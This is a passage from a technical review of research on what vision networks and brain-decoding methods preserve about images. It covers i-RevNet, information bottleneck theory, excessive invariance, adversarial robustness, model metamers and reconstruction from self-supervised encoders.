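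They also gave the generators the target image's true features instead of features estimated from a brain scan. The resulting images had similar content but did not look much like the originals. A generator that fails this test loses visual details even when the signal is perfect, so details missing from its images are not evidence about what the brain or a network layer represents.

Mayo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *BrainBits*, measured how much signal the reconstructions need. They compressed about 14,000 measurements from the visual areas to a bottleneck of 50 numbers and retrained the rest of the method. The reconstructions kept 75% to 100% of their original score, depending on the similarity measure. They recommend reporting how the score changes with bottleneck size for every method, along with the scores for pure noise and for perfectly predicted features. *Seeing Without Seeing*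 (2026) adds that when the signal weakens, the output approaches the generator's typical picture for the class, and common similarity scores may not register the change.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) measures how strongly a convincing picture counts as evidence by dividing the probability of getting one when the signal contains the information by the probability of getting one when it doesn't. If these are 0.95 and 0.90, the ratio is 1.06 and the picture is very weak evidence. If the test is instead to use the reconstruction to pick the original out of 100 candidates, a faithful reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and an uninformative one 1%, for a ratio of 90. The candidates must be similar enough that knowing the category isn't enough to identify the original.

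The comparison must also use a different feature space from the one the method optimised. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite reconstructions that matched the correct image of a pair about 75% of the time when compared in the feature space used to make them, but their pixel correlation with the original was close to chance. LPIPS had favoured the 2016 generator for a similar reason.

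## 2018: networks that discard nothing and still classify

Reconstructions from AlexNet and its successors become less faithful with depth. Many researchers took this as support for the idea that such networks succeed because each layer filters out some detail that doesn't help to name the object, until little more than the class remains. Teterwak and colleagues describe this idea as a common belief. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) tested it in *i-RevNet* by building a network that cannot discard anything before its final step. The network classified ImageNet photographs about as well as comparable ordinary networks.

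### Compression as a theory of learning

The formal version of the belief is the information bottleneck, which Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied to deep networks. It relies on mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For an image X, its label Y and the code T at some layer, the best code minimises

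I(X; T) − β·I(T; Y)

The first term measures how much the code reveals about the image, the second measures how much it reveals about the label, and β sets the weight of the second. Suppose there are four equally common pictures, two of cats and two of dogs. A code that gives each picture its own number holds 2 bits about the picture and 1 bit about the species. A code that records only the species holds 1 bit about each. With β = 2, the first code scores 2 − 2 = 0 and the second scores 1 − 2 = −1. A lower score is better, so the second code is better even though both identify the species perfectly.

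Tishby and Zaslavsky prefer the smaller code because training data are limited. With K distinct codes and n training examples, the information about the label measured on the training set may differ from the true figure by a margin proportional to K/√n. If every picture has its own code, K is huge and the margin is too large to be useful. They conclude that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on new images. But the margin is a worst case, so a large one doesn't imply poor performance.

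Two years later, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported observing this compression in small networks trained on an artificial two-class task. The hidden layers quickly gained information about the label, then lost information about the input over a much longer phase. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) reviews the dispute that followed. Andrew Saxe and colleagues retrained the same network with ReLUs instead of tanh, and it classified about as well without any compression phase.

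Goldfeld and Polyanskiy also explain why the measurements were misleading. A tanh network with no randomness can give every image in a dataset its own code, even if some codes are extremely close together. The mutual information between image and code then stays at its maximum in every layer throughout training. The early experiments had sorted the activations into bins before calculating the information, so codes that moved close together landed in the same bin. The apparent loss of information came from the codes of images with the same label clustering together.

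The theory still has followers, but *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) calls the causal link between compression and generalisation ambiguous. Networks can generalise well without clear compression, and can compress yet generalise badly.

### How i-RevNet keeps everything

i-RevNet uses ordinary convolutions and ReLUs but arranges them so that the network can undo every block. It builds on RevNet, a 2017 design by Aidan Gomez and colleagues that saves memory by recomputing activations backwards instead of storing them. RevNet still contained max pooling and other steps with no inverse, which Jacobsen and colleagues replaced.

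Each block splits the channels into two halves of equal size, x and x̃, and computes

new x = S(x̃)

new x̃ = x + F(x̃)

F is a stack of three convolutions with ReLUs and normalisation. S either leaves its input alone or rearranges it. To run the block backwards, one computes

x̃ = S⁻¹(new x)

x = new x̃ − F(x̃)

The first line recovers x̃, so the second can compute F(x̃) again and subtract it. This never requires inverting F, so F can be any function, as *NICE* (2014) pointed out when it introduced this kind of additive step for generating images.

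Suppose a block has x = (4, 1) and x̃ = (2, −3), S leaves its input unchanged, and F sets negative numbers to zero and doubles the rest. Then F(x̃) = (4, 0), and the block outputs (2, −3) and (4, 1) + (4, 0) = (8, 1). The first output is x̃, so we can compute F(x̃) from it and subtract the result from (8, 1) to recover x = (4, 1). F turns the −3 into a zero, which isn't enough to recover it, but the block also passes the −3 along unchanged. The halves swap roles from block to block, so the network eventually transforms both.

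S shrinks the grid by rearranging its values, whereas ordinary networks discard some of them. It moves the four values in each 2 × 2 square of a channel into four channels at a single position. A 4 × 4 grid with one channel becomes a 2 × 2 grid with four channels, and both hold 16 numbers. In one version of i-RevNet, a photograph enters as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers and leaves the last block as a 7 × 7 grid with 3,072 channels, which is again 150,528 numbers. The network discards information only after that block, when it averages each channel over the 49 positions, applies a ReLU and computes the 1,000 logits from the 3,072 averages.

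That version is bijective, meaning every image has its own code and every possible code belongs to an image. A second version is only injective, meaning two images never share a code, but some codes belong to no image. It pads the input with channels of zeros, which doubles the count to about 300,000 numbers and makes the later layers wider. The table gives the share of ImageNet validation images for which each network's top prediction was wrong.

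| Network | Invertible up to the final step | Top-1 error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, injective | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, bijective | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

### What the results refute

The injective i-RevNet is as accurate as the ResNet, which shows that a network does not have to lose information layer by layer to classify photographs well. However, it needs seven times as many parameters. The bijective version has about as many parameters as the ResNet, but its error rate is two percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues think further tuning would narrow this gap, since they tried few settings.

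To find out how i-RevNet classifies without discarding anything, Jacobsen and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the features at successive depths, using 100 of the ImageNet classes. One gave each image the label of its nearest neighbour, and the other separated the classes with flat boundaries. Both became steadily more accurate with depth, much as they did on a ResNet. At the final layer, accuracy fell noticeably only when the researchers kept fewer than about 200 of the directions in which the features varied most. The network thus concentrates what distinguishes the classes in these few directions and keeps the rest of the image in the others.

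Darlow and Storkey (2020) reply in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* that a network like i-RevNet may progressively separate the irrelevant parts of an image from the relevant ones, so that the final step can drop the irrelevant parts all at once. This preserves a weaker form of the belief, in which a classifier has to ignore irrelevant detail somewhere but can do so at the end.

The i-RevNet results don't show whether ordinary networks lose information, because Jacobsen and colleagues designed i-RevNet to lose none. Darlow and Storkey therefore tested an ordinary ResNet. They trained it on small photographs in ten classes and, at various points in its training, trained PixelCNN++ decoders to predict the image from the code. As in Nash and colleagues' work, this gives a lower bound on the information in the code.

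The estimates rose for the first five to ten passes through the data and then fell. By the end of training, they were 267 nats below their peak at the output of the second of the network's three stages, 120 nats below at the output of the third and 67 nats below after the final pooling. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) Samples generated from the code of a horse became more varied over the same period but still showed horses. In other examples, the code kept the colour of the background after ten passes, although the class did not depend on it.

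This looks like the compression that the theory predicts, but a lower bound can also fall because the information has become harder for the decoder to extract. Darlow and Storkey accept that they are estimating usable information. They also found that the estimate fell in an autoencoder, for which no detail of the image is irrelevant. So compression during training doesn't by itself show that a network is discarding what its task doesn't need.

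A newer measurement separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, took the patch of input that a convolutional layer reads at one position and tried to reconstruct it from the layer's output there, using a linear decoder. They did this for nine ImageNet networks. In seven of them, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovered fell from about 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last. (These figures leave out layers with 1 × 1 filters.)

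Random weights gave similar results. When Spiridonov and colleagues replaced a layer's trained weights with random ones, average recovery rose in 10 of 13 models, four of them trained on smaller images. But the largest average difference was only 10 percentage points, in AlexNet. The best predictor of recovery was how many independent directions the input patches vary in, compared with the number of output channels. Much of the loss at a layer therefore comes from passing varied input through too few channels, and the layer's training adds comparatively little.

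These figures are also lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more wherever a layer was a real bottleneck. Each decoder used the features at a single position, but neighbouring patches overlap in the full network, so the whole grid may preserve more than any one position does.

### Why an exact inverse can still be fragile

Inverting the bijective i-RevNet only requires running its blocks backwards. ImageNet validation images differed from their reconstructions by an average of about three millionths of the image's norm. For images of random noise the figure was five millionths, so the inverse doesn't depend on a natural-image prior. Jacobsen and colleagues also averaged the codes of two photographs in varying proportions and inverted the results, which gave noisy but mostly recognisable pictures. A trained decoder's prior can hide such noise, but an exact inverse gives the image that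 the network maps to the mixed code.

Without the backwards formula, the same code would be very hard to invert. Near a given image, the network behaves almost like a linear map, stretching small changes in some directions and shrinking them in others by factors called singular values. If a one-unit change to the image moves the code by 10 units in one direction and by 0.1 in another, an error of 0.1 in the code corresponds to an image error of 0.01 units in the first direction and a whole unit in the second. An inverse with such a large spread of factors is called ill-conditioned.

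Jacobsen and colleagues calculated the singular values for a typical photograph. The largest 1,000 account for 80% of the sum of all the squared values, and the largest 10,000 account for 97%. On a root-mean-square average, the network stretches changes in the top 1,000 directions about 60 times as much as changes in the 140,528 directions outside the top 10,000.

The network needs some spread of this kind to emphasise anything. *NICE* notes that an additive step preserves volume, and rearranging numbers does too, so the singular values of the bijective i-RevNet multiply to 1. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)* (2020) notes that its own volume-preserving network can expand some dimensions only by shrinking others. Likewise, if i-RevNet stretches the differences between classes, it has to shrink something else. A search that matches a code only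 approximately can miss these shrunken details, as may have happened with colour in the 2014 reconstructions.

Even a network with an explicit inverse can fail to recover its input, because computers round numbers. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, compared additive blocks like those of i-RevNet with affine blocks, which also multiply one half of the features by a factor computed from the other half. In their toy example, each affine block multiplies a number by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. Undoing the block divides by 0.1, making any rounding error ten times larger. A rounding error of one part in ten million grows to the size of the original number within seven blocks.

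The same thing happened in real classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The additive network was right 89.7% of the time, and its inverse worked. The affine network was right 89.1% of the time, but its smallest singular value was about 2 × 10⁻¹² and its reconstruction error was infinite. When Behrmann and colleagues added a training penalty that discourages extreme stretching in either direction, the affine network became invertible in practice, with an accuracy of 89.5%. A network's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its inverse works. A proof that a network is injective guarantees that different inputs have different codes, but the difference may be too small for a computer to register. The same limit applies to later proofs about language models.

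### Same scores, different picture

An invertible network also lets us see exactly what a classifier ignores. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) removed i-RevNet's last lossy step. In their fully invertible RevNet, 1,000 of the output numbers serve directly as the logits. The classifier does not use the rest, which the researchers call nuisance variables. There would be 149,528 of them for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. The network's top-1 error on ImageNet is 29.5%, between the standard networks VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet18 (30.4%).

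They then took the logits of one image, joined them to the nuisance variables of another, and ran the network backwards. They call this metameric sampling, after metamers, different inputs that produce the same response. For example, a network could take two pixels, a and b, and output the logit a + b and the nuisance variable b − a. The image (3, 5) has a logit of 8, and the image (9, 1) has a nuisance variable of −8. The only image with both values is (8, 0). It has the same logit as (3, 5) but is bright on the left and dark on the right, like (9, 1).

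On ImageNet, the hybrids looked like the images that had supplied the nuisance variables, so pictures of entirely different things had the same 1,000 logits and therefore the same probability for every class. Most hybrids looked close to natural photographs, with occasional coloured artefacts. Unlike the unnatural images from the 2014 search, they matched the logits exactly, and a person would confidently give them a different label.

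Jacobsen and colleagues call this excessive invariance and describe it as the reverse of the better-known adversarial example, in which a tiny change that people don't notice alters the classifier's answer. With excessive invariance, the classifier's output stays the same even when a change to the image would lead people to classify it differently.

To check that invertible networks weren't a special case, they attacked a standard ResNet-152. This network has no inverse, so they started from one image and adjusted its pixels for 3,000 steps to bring its logits as close as possible to another image's. The ResNet failed in the same way, though the logits matched only approximately. Tatu and colleagues had attacked SIFT in a similar way in 2011.

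They blame the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for giving the right label but not for using all the evidence. On handwritten digits, the fully invertible network had an error of 0.39%. They trained a second classifier on the nuisance variables alone, and it had an error of 0.34%. The part of the code that the network ignored therefore identified the digit at least as well as the part it used.

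They also showed that a network may classify images using very little evidence. They added a single pixel to each training digit, at a position that revealed the class, and trained a ResNet on these images. The ResNet made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of the test digits when the extra pixel was absent. The fully invertible network misclassified 57.1%.

As a remedy, Jacobsen and colleagues trained the network to make the second classifier fail, which pushes information about the class out of the nuisance variables. The second classifier's error on ordinary digits rose to 27.7%, while the network's error stayed at 0.38%. Exchanging nuisance variables then changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. In the experiment with the extra pixel, the remedy reduced the network's test error from 57.1% to 34.7%. They demonstrated it only on digits, so it is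 unclear whether it would work as well on photographs.

### Natural images and arbitrary ones

Jacobsen and colleagues concluded that the logits contain only a small fraction of the information people use to tell classes apart, while Teterwak and colleagues concluded from their reconstructions that logits are rich in visual detail. The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different sets of images, as in the earlier dispute over colour and position.

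Identifying one photograph among the 1.2 million in the ImageNet training set takes about 20 bits, and 1,000 logits can easily hold that much. The logits may therefore come close to identifying a picture if it is known to be a photograph, apart from details such as whether it is mirrored. But if any grid of pixels is allowed, images with the same logits can show almost anything.

In the fully invertible network, a decoder that reconstructs a photograph from its logits is in effect predicting the missing nuisance variables. It can do so because logits typical of a beach, for example, usually come with nuisance variables that describe sand and sea. Metameric sampling deliberately breaks this link by combining the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another. If the two were statistically independent, as Jacobsen and colleagues note, the combined images would be ordinary samples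 from the distribution of real images. But a decoder could not then use the logits to predict the nuisance variables and fill in the picture.

If a hybrid image looked like a dog but had the logits of a beach photograph, a decoder trained on this network's logits would reconstruct the beach, because the two images' logits are identical. Testing the decoder on photographs wouldn't reveal this error, since photographs don't contain such combinations.

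Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the same gap with an artificial task in which a classifier decides which of two spheres a point lies on. Suppose the spheres have 100 dimensions and radii of 1 and 10. A classifier that ignores the last coordinate can still be right on every test point, because a random point's distance from the centre hardly depends on any one of its 100 coordinates. But someone can deliberately move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the last coordinate, and the classifier's answer will stay the same.

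Much smaller departures from natural images can also make logits a less reliable guide to appearance. Teterwak and colleagues slightly altered photographs so that a standard ResNet-152 misclassified them, then reconstructed the altered images from their logits. The reconstruction of a fire engine had a different colour and shape, and no longer looked like one. With the adversarially robust network, reconstructions of altered photographs were about as faithful as those of other misclassified images.

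## 2019 to 2025: images a network treats as the same and people do not

Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted one photograph until a standard ResNet gave it the same logits as another. This was in effect an inversion search that started from a photograph and used no image prior. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues ran a similar search on a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially robust one, adjusting one photograph to match the code of a second. With the standard network, the codes matched closely but the picture still looked like the first photograph. With the robust network, the picture came to resemble the second.

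### Why the picture stays where it started

The code here is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, 2,048 numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. If R(x) is the code of an image x, the search starts from a source image x₁ and looks for a change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

where x₂ is the target image. It runs for 10,000 steps of gradient descent, and nothing in it rewards smooth or natural-looking pictures.

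A made-up example shows how the code can change so much while the picture changes so little. Suppose an image has a visible shape of strength s and a faint, fine-grained pattern of strength t, and a network's code for the image is s + 50t. The source image has s = 0 and t = 0, and the target code is 10. Gradient descent changes each strength in proportion to its effect on the code, so it changes t 50 times as much as s. It ends at about s = 0.004 and t = 0.2, where the code matches the target and the picture looks the same. The image with s = 10 and t = 0 has the same code and shows the shape clearly, but the search stops long before reaching it.

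Adversarial training makes the network less sensitive to such faint patterns. Standard training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over images x and labels y. Engstrom and colleagues instead minimise the average of the worst loss that a small change can cause:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

For each training photograph, training first uses seven gradient steps to search for the change of length at most ε that increases the loss most. It then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered photograph correctly. With pixel values between 0 and 1, ε is 3. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image, alters each value by about 0.008, or two of the 256 brightness levels.

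If this training reduced the weight on t from 50 to 0.1 in the example, the same search would end near s = 9.9 and t = 1, and the shape would appear.

Robustness reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, the standard network correctly classified 76.1% of unaltered test photographs but 0.1% of those altered by an attack of this size. The robust network correctly classified 57.9% and 35.2%, respectively. Most of the inversions used an easier dataset, Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the classes into nine broad ones such as dogs, birds and insects. There the robust network's accuracy on unaltered photographs was 92.4%, compared with 98.0% for the standard one.

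### Tests of the robust network

The robust network's reconstructions resembled the target whether the search started from noise or from unrelated photographs. But adversarial training covered only changes of length 3 or less, so a slightly longer change might still have reached the target's code without altering the picture much. Engstrom and colleagues checked this by limiting how far the search could move from the source image and gradually raising the limit. The search came close to the target's code while staying near the source on the standard network, but on the robust network it could not match the code closely until the limit was far above 3. Even under a tight limit, when the match was poor, the picture showed some recognisable features of the target.

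They conclude that two images may have to look alike for a robust network to give them similar codes. They base this on a search that found no exceptions, which does not prove that none exist.

They also inverted the codes of photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine, and of structured random patterns. They started from noise, and the results consistently resembled the targets. As with the digits that Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed, the unfamiliar shapes must have come from the codes. When they mixed the robust network's codes for two photographs and inverted the mixture, they got smooth, plausible blends instead of one photograph laid over the other.

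Most earlier methods used a smoothness penalty or a trained decoder. Engstrom and colleagues object to both because the result mixes what the network encodes with what the penalty or decoder adds. In their approach, people instead decide before training which changes the network should learn to ignore. Small changes in pixel values are a reasonable choice because people ignore them too. Training builds this choice into the network's weights, so the reconstructed image depends only on the network, the starting image and the search.

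But the reconstructions then come from a different and less accurate network, so they can't show what the standard one encodes. They do help explain why Teterwak and colleagues later got more faithful reconstructions from the logits of robust networks.

### What people recognise

Engstrom and colleagues judged resemblance by looking at examples. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues made model metamers, synthetic images that match a photograph's code at a chosen layer, and asked people what the images showed.

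Each metamer starts as white noise. As in Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, the search minimises the feature error relative to the size of the photograph's code, but it uses no prior and takes 24,000 steps. The maximum step length starts at 1 and halves every 3,000 steps. For codes taken just after a ReLU, the researchers had to treat the derivative at that layer as 1 everywhere, because noise leaves many units there at zero, where the derivative is also zero and gives the search no direction.

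They kept a metamer only if the network put it in the same class as the original photograph and gave the two images sufficiently similar codes. On three separate measures, the two codes had to match better than the codes of a million random image pairs matched each other. Most of the metamers they used had codes whose correlation with the photograph's was close to 1.

In a network that passes information only forwards, two images with the same code at one layer have the same codes at every later layer, so the set of metamers can only grow with depth. If people shared the network's invariances, they would still recognise, for example, a last-layer metamer of a bear photograph as a bear. The researchers didn't require the metamer to look identical to the photograph, since people can see many differences that don't matter for naming the object.

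The test used 400 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and then clicked on one of 16 icons, so guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. About 20 people took part in each experiment. People identified roughly 89% of unaltered photographs in an earlier laboratory version, and the online participants did at least as well.

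Feather and colleagues tested five standard networks, including some of the best at predicting activity in the brain's visual areas, and later five more trained on larger datasets. For all ten, people's recognition of the metamers fell with layer depth and was near chance at the last layers, although the networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise. People's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern, so the images apparently didn't suggest a particular wrong object.

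Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, repeated the procedure on ResNet-50 with 120 photographs in 12 categories, using twelve other networks instead of people as judges. Guessing among the 12 categories would give 8.3% accuracy.

| Layer matched | Standard network's metamers, standard judges | Standard network's metamers, robust judges | Robust network's metamers, standard judges | Robust network's metamers, robust judges |
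|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Middle layer | 93.9% | 88.3% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Late layer | 31.0% | 12.1% | 99.4% | 99.0% |

The collapse at the late layer fits the human results, but these metamers were poor matches. Their late-layer codes were on average 357 units from the originals', nearly as far apart as the codes of two photographs of the same category, which were 385 units apart. For the robust network, the corresponding distances were 8 and 239. Failed searches may therefore explain part of the 12% and 31%. This is less of a concern for the human results, because Feather and colleagues discarded bad matches and found that the closeness of the remaining ones did not predict how well people recognised them.

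### Which changes to a network help

One possible cause is training on labels, which might teach a network to ignore everything irrelevant to its list of classes. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels to give similar codes to different crops of the same picture. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate layers, but recognition still approached chance at the final layers. The known tendency of such networks to rely on texture did not explain the result either. Two networks trained on images with altered textures, which forces them to use shape more, had metamers that were just as unrecognisable.

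Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise in every network tested. Training with random changes of the same size did not, so the benefit doesn't come just from seeing slightly altered pictures. People still recognised late-layer metamers from the adversarially trained networks less well than photographs. They also chose among only 16 icons, which makes even badly distorted images seem fairly recognisable.

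The researchers also added Mahendran and Vedaldi's two penalties to the search on a standard AlexNet. People recognised more of the resulting images than they did without the penalties, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet. The penalties also made the codes harder to match. At the output of the first ReLU layer, only 2 of 400 metamers made with the strongest smoothness penalty passed the checks. The researchers had left such priors out of the main experiments because a prior that favours natural-looking images can hide the differences between networks and people that the test is meant to find.

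Across 26 vision networks, the more robust ones tended to have more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but mostly because adversarially trained networks did better on both measures. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust to attacks, but people recognised the metamers of one much more often. That version smooths its feature maps before sampling them more coarsely, which prevents aliasing, where fine patterns turn into false coarse ones because the network samples too few points. The other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise during training. The gain from smoothing was mainly at intermediate layers, with little improvement at the last ones. Coarse sampling had already caused the isolated spikes in the 2014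 reconstructions, and here it seems to affect which images the network confuses.

### Metamers shown to other networks

Feather and colleagues tested whether standard networks share invariances that people lack by showing each network's metamers to all the other vision networks in their study. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but they recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often. Across 219 network layers, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Many of a standard network's invariances are therefore specific to that network and not required by the task.

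People might also have peculiar invariances, which this method couldn't find because nobody can run the search on a brain. If so, the metamers would reveal a property of all recognition systems rather than a flaw in artificial ones. Feather and colleagues reply that adversarial training and smoothing considerably reduced the peculiar invariances, so a recognition system doesn't need to have so many.

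Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, reasoned that an image matched on several networks at once could not depend on the peculiarities of any single one. Their search rotated through the networks, taking ten steps towards the target's code in each before moving to the next, for 40,000 steps in total. One set of networks was AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. They matched layers 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through each network, then had about 25 networks outside the set classify the resulting images.

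Standard and robust sets of convolutional networks both gave recognisable metamers at the late layer. The judging networks recognised, on average, 48% of metamers from the early layer, 55% from the middle layer and 42% from the late layer. In earlier experiments, recognition for late layers was usually below 20%. By contrast, a set of standard transformers gave images that did not look natural and were not well recognised, and a set of robust transformers gave natural-looking images that other networks often misclassified.

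The result for the early layer is suspiciously low, since metamers of single networks are almost perfectly recognisable there. The rotating search may have stopped well short of a close match. Noise left in the images may also have made the judges misclassify them. Lukas and colleagues note that small changes can make networks misclassify pictures that people still identify easily, and they had no human participants to test this. The late-layer result is still a clear improvement. It means that images matched to several networks at once are more likely to be recognisable, not that any one network has fewer unrecognisable metamers.

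### A search for distant images

A metamer search looks for an image whose code is as close as possible to the target. Tausani and colleagues designed a search, called Stretch-and-Squeeze, that also makes the image as different as possible from a reference image while keeping one unit's response near the level the reference produces. The unit is typically the logit for a class such as "cup", and the difference is measured in the pixels, in a middle layer or in a late one.

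It searches with an evolutionary algorithm, without using derivatives. The algorithm changes lists of 4,096 numbers, which an image generator turns into pictures. In each round it ranks 50 pictures on both goals together, placing a picture lower if another does at least as well on both and better on one. It then draws new lists based on the best 30%, and repeats this for up to 500 rounds.

The kind of change depended on where the difference was measured. Changes measured in pixels were mostly in brightness and contrast. Those measured in the middle layer were mainly in texture and colour, and those measured in the late layer were mainly in viewpoint or the number of objects. The extra objects resemble the repeated flamingos from 2014, although the two methods have almost nothing in common.

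For the late layer of the standard ResNet-50, standard judges recognised 77.9% of the new images, compared with 31.0% of the metamers. Robust judges recognised 63.6% and 12.1%, respectively. Yet the new images were much further from the originals in that layer's features, at 858 units compared with 357 for the metamers. A standard network evidently tolerates large changes that leave the object recognisable, and the usual search had failed to find them.

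The two searches also differ in their image priors and in what they preserve, so this doesn't show that gradients were the cause. The new search's generator, Dosovitskiy and Brox's 2016 network, was trained on photographs, which gives the search a strong natural-image prior that the metamer search lacks. Tausani and colleagues observe that their images lack the fine patterns typical of standard networks, and suggest that the generator suppresses these patterns. The new search also preserves only one unit's response, whereas a metamer has to match the whole layer. A generator of photograph-like images that must keep the "cup" logit high will tend to produce cups. Running the metamer search through the same generator, or the evolutionary search directly on pixels, would help separate these effects.

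For the robust network the result was reversed. Judges recognised about 99% of its late-layer metamers but only 72% (standard judges) or 89% (robust judges) of the distant images. Robust networks thus tolerate some changes that make an object hard to identify, and a search that stays close to the original image can miss these changes.

Twenty-five people also classified images from the new search, each shown for 50 milliseconds. Overall, they recognised the robust network's images more often than the standard network's. But the robust network's images became harder to recognise as the search measured difference in deeper layers, while the standard network's were easiest to recognise when the search used the late layer. The advantage of robust training was therefore smallest at that layer. The participants saw no metamers, so the direct comparison between the two methods relies on classifications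 by networks.

### How much depends on the search

If a network represents a patch of noise in nearly the same way as a photograph of a bear, it has an invariance that people lack, regardless of how the noise was found. Feather and colleagues accept that their search may sample a network's metamers unevenly, but point out that this can't explain why people fail to recognise the ones it finds. When they varied the optimisation procedure, the images looked different but people recognised them just as poorly.

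The metamers can't show how much of the full set looks like noise. In the made-up example, the code 10 belongs to an image with a clear shape and to one with a faint pattern. Gradient descent from zero finds only the second, which doesn't show which kind is more common. The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Feather and colleagues concede that the search might find one network's peculiar invariances more readily than another's, though they know of no reason to think it does.

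How closely a network's invariances appear to match people's can depend on how the search for matching images is run. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) adds a term that steers the search towards matching images that look different to people. With this term, any model appears to share very few invariances with people. The recognisable pictures from robust networks are therefore what a plain search tends to find, and other images with matching codes can look quite different. The paper recommends leaving such terms out when comparing models, which treats every model alike. But the plain search is also biased, because it changes most whatever the network is most sensitive to. Overall, there is strong evidence that unrecognisable matches exist, but much weaker evidence about how typical they are or which networks most closely resemble people.

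All these experiments start with images that a model treats as the same and then test people on them. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, instead measured people's own metamers by altering a photograph step by step and adjusting the size of the change according to whether the participant could still tell it from the original. A robust ResNet-50 supplied only the directions of change, which were based on texture statistics (the Gram matrices used in style transfer) from an early, a middle and a late layer. People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to those based on the late one, which suggests that the model resembles human vision less well in its early processing. Feather and colleagues had found the largest differences in the last layers, but their participants named objects, while participants in *MAME* judged whether two images looked the same.

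## 2021 to 2026: reconstructing images from general-purpose vision encoders

Most networks in the earlier experiments learned to classify labelled photographs. Researchers now often train general-purpose vision networks, called encoders, without class labels and reuse them for many tasks, such as recognising objects or supplying the image input of a language model. Most of these encoders never have to reproduce an image during training, and some training methods explicitly reward them for ignoring colour and position. They may therefore not keep more of the image than a classifier does, even though a later task might need the extra detail.

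### How these encoders learn

Several methods train encoders on images alone. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and shifting its colours. It trains the network to give the two copies similar codes and different photographs dissimilar ones. DINO also compares altered copies, but it trains one network to match the output of another, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first network's. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are its successors. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides most of the image and learns to fill in the missing pixels.

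CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned images, so that the code of an image is close to the code of its own caption and far from the codes of other captions. SigLIP is a version of CLIP with a different loss.

Most of these encoders are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a patch token. Every layer then updates each token using information from all the others. The layers don't pool tokens, so the grid of tokens stays the same size throughout the network. An image of 256 × 256 pixels gives 256 tokens, and in a medium-sized model each token has 768 numbers. The total is 196,608 numbers, the same as the number of pixel values in the image. A shortage of numbers therefore doesn't explain any detail these transformers lose, though it might in AlexNet's last layers.

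### Many images from one vector

In *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) studied ResNet-50 encoders trained without labels. These encoders turn an image into a code, a vector of 2,048 numbers with no spatial layout. The researchers used a diffusion model to generate many images from a single code.

A diffusion model is trained to predict the noise in photographs that have been mixed with random noise in varying proportions. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The steps have to be small because each prediction is an average over all the images that are still possible. In the two-pixel example, where the code 5 fits both (3, 5) and (5, 3), the first prediction would be their average, (4, 4). After a small step in that direction, the remaining noise happens to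 make one of the two images slightly more likely, so the next prediction is closer to that image. The process ends at each image half the time.

Bordes and colleagues supply the encoder's code to the generator at every step, through its normalisation layers. They picture generating an image as moving from noise to a set of images. A search such as Mahendran and Vedaldi's reaches the set with the right code, but usually at an image that looks unnatural. An ordinary diffusion model reaches the set of natural images, whatever their codes. Theirs is designed to reach the intersection of the two sets.

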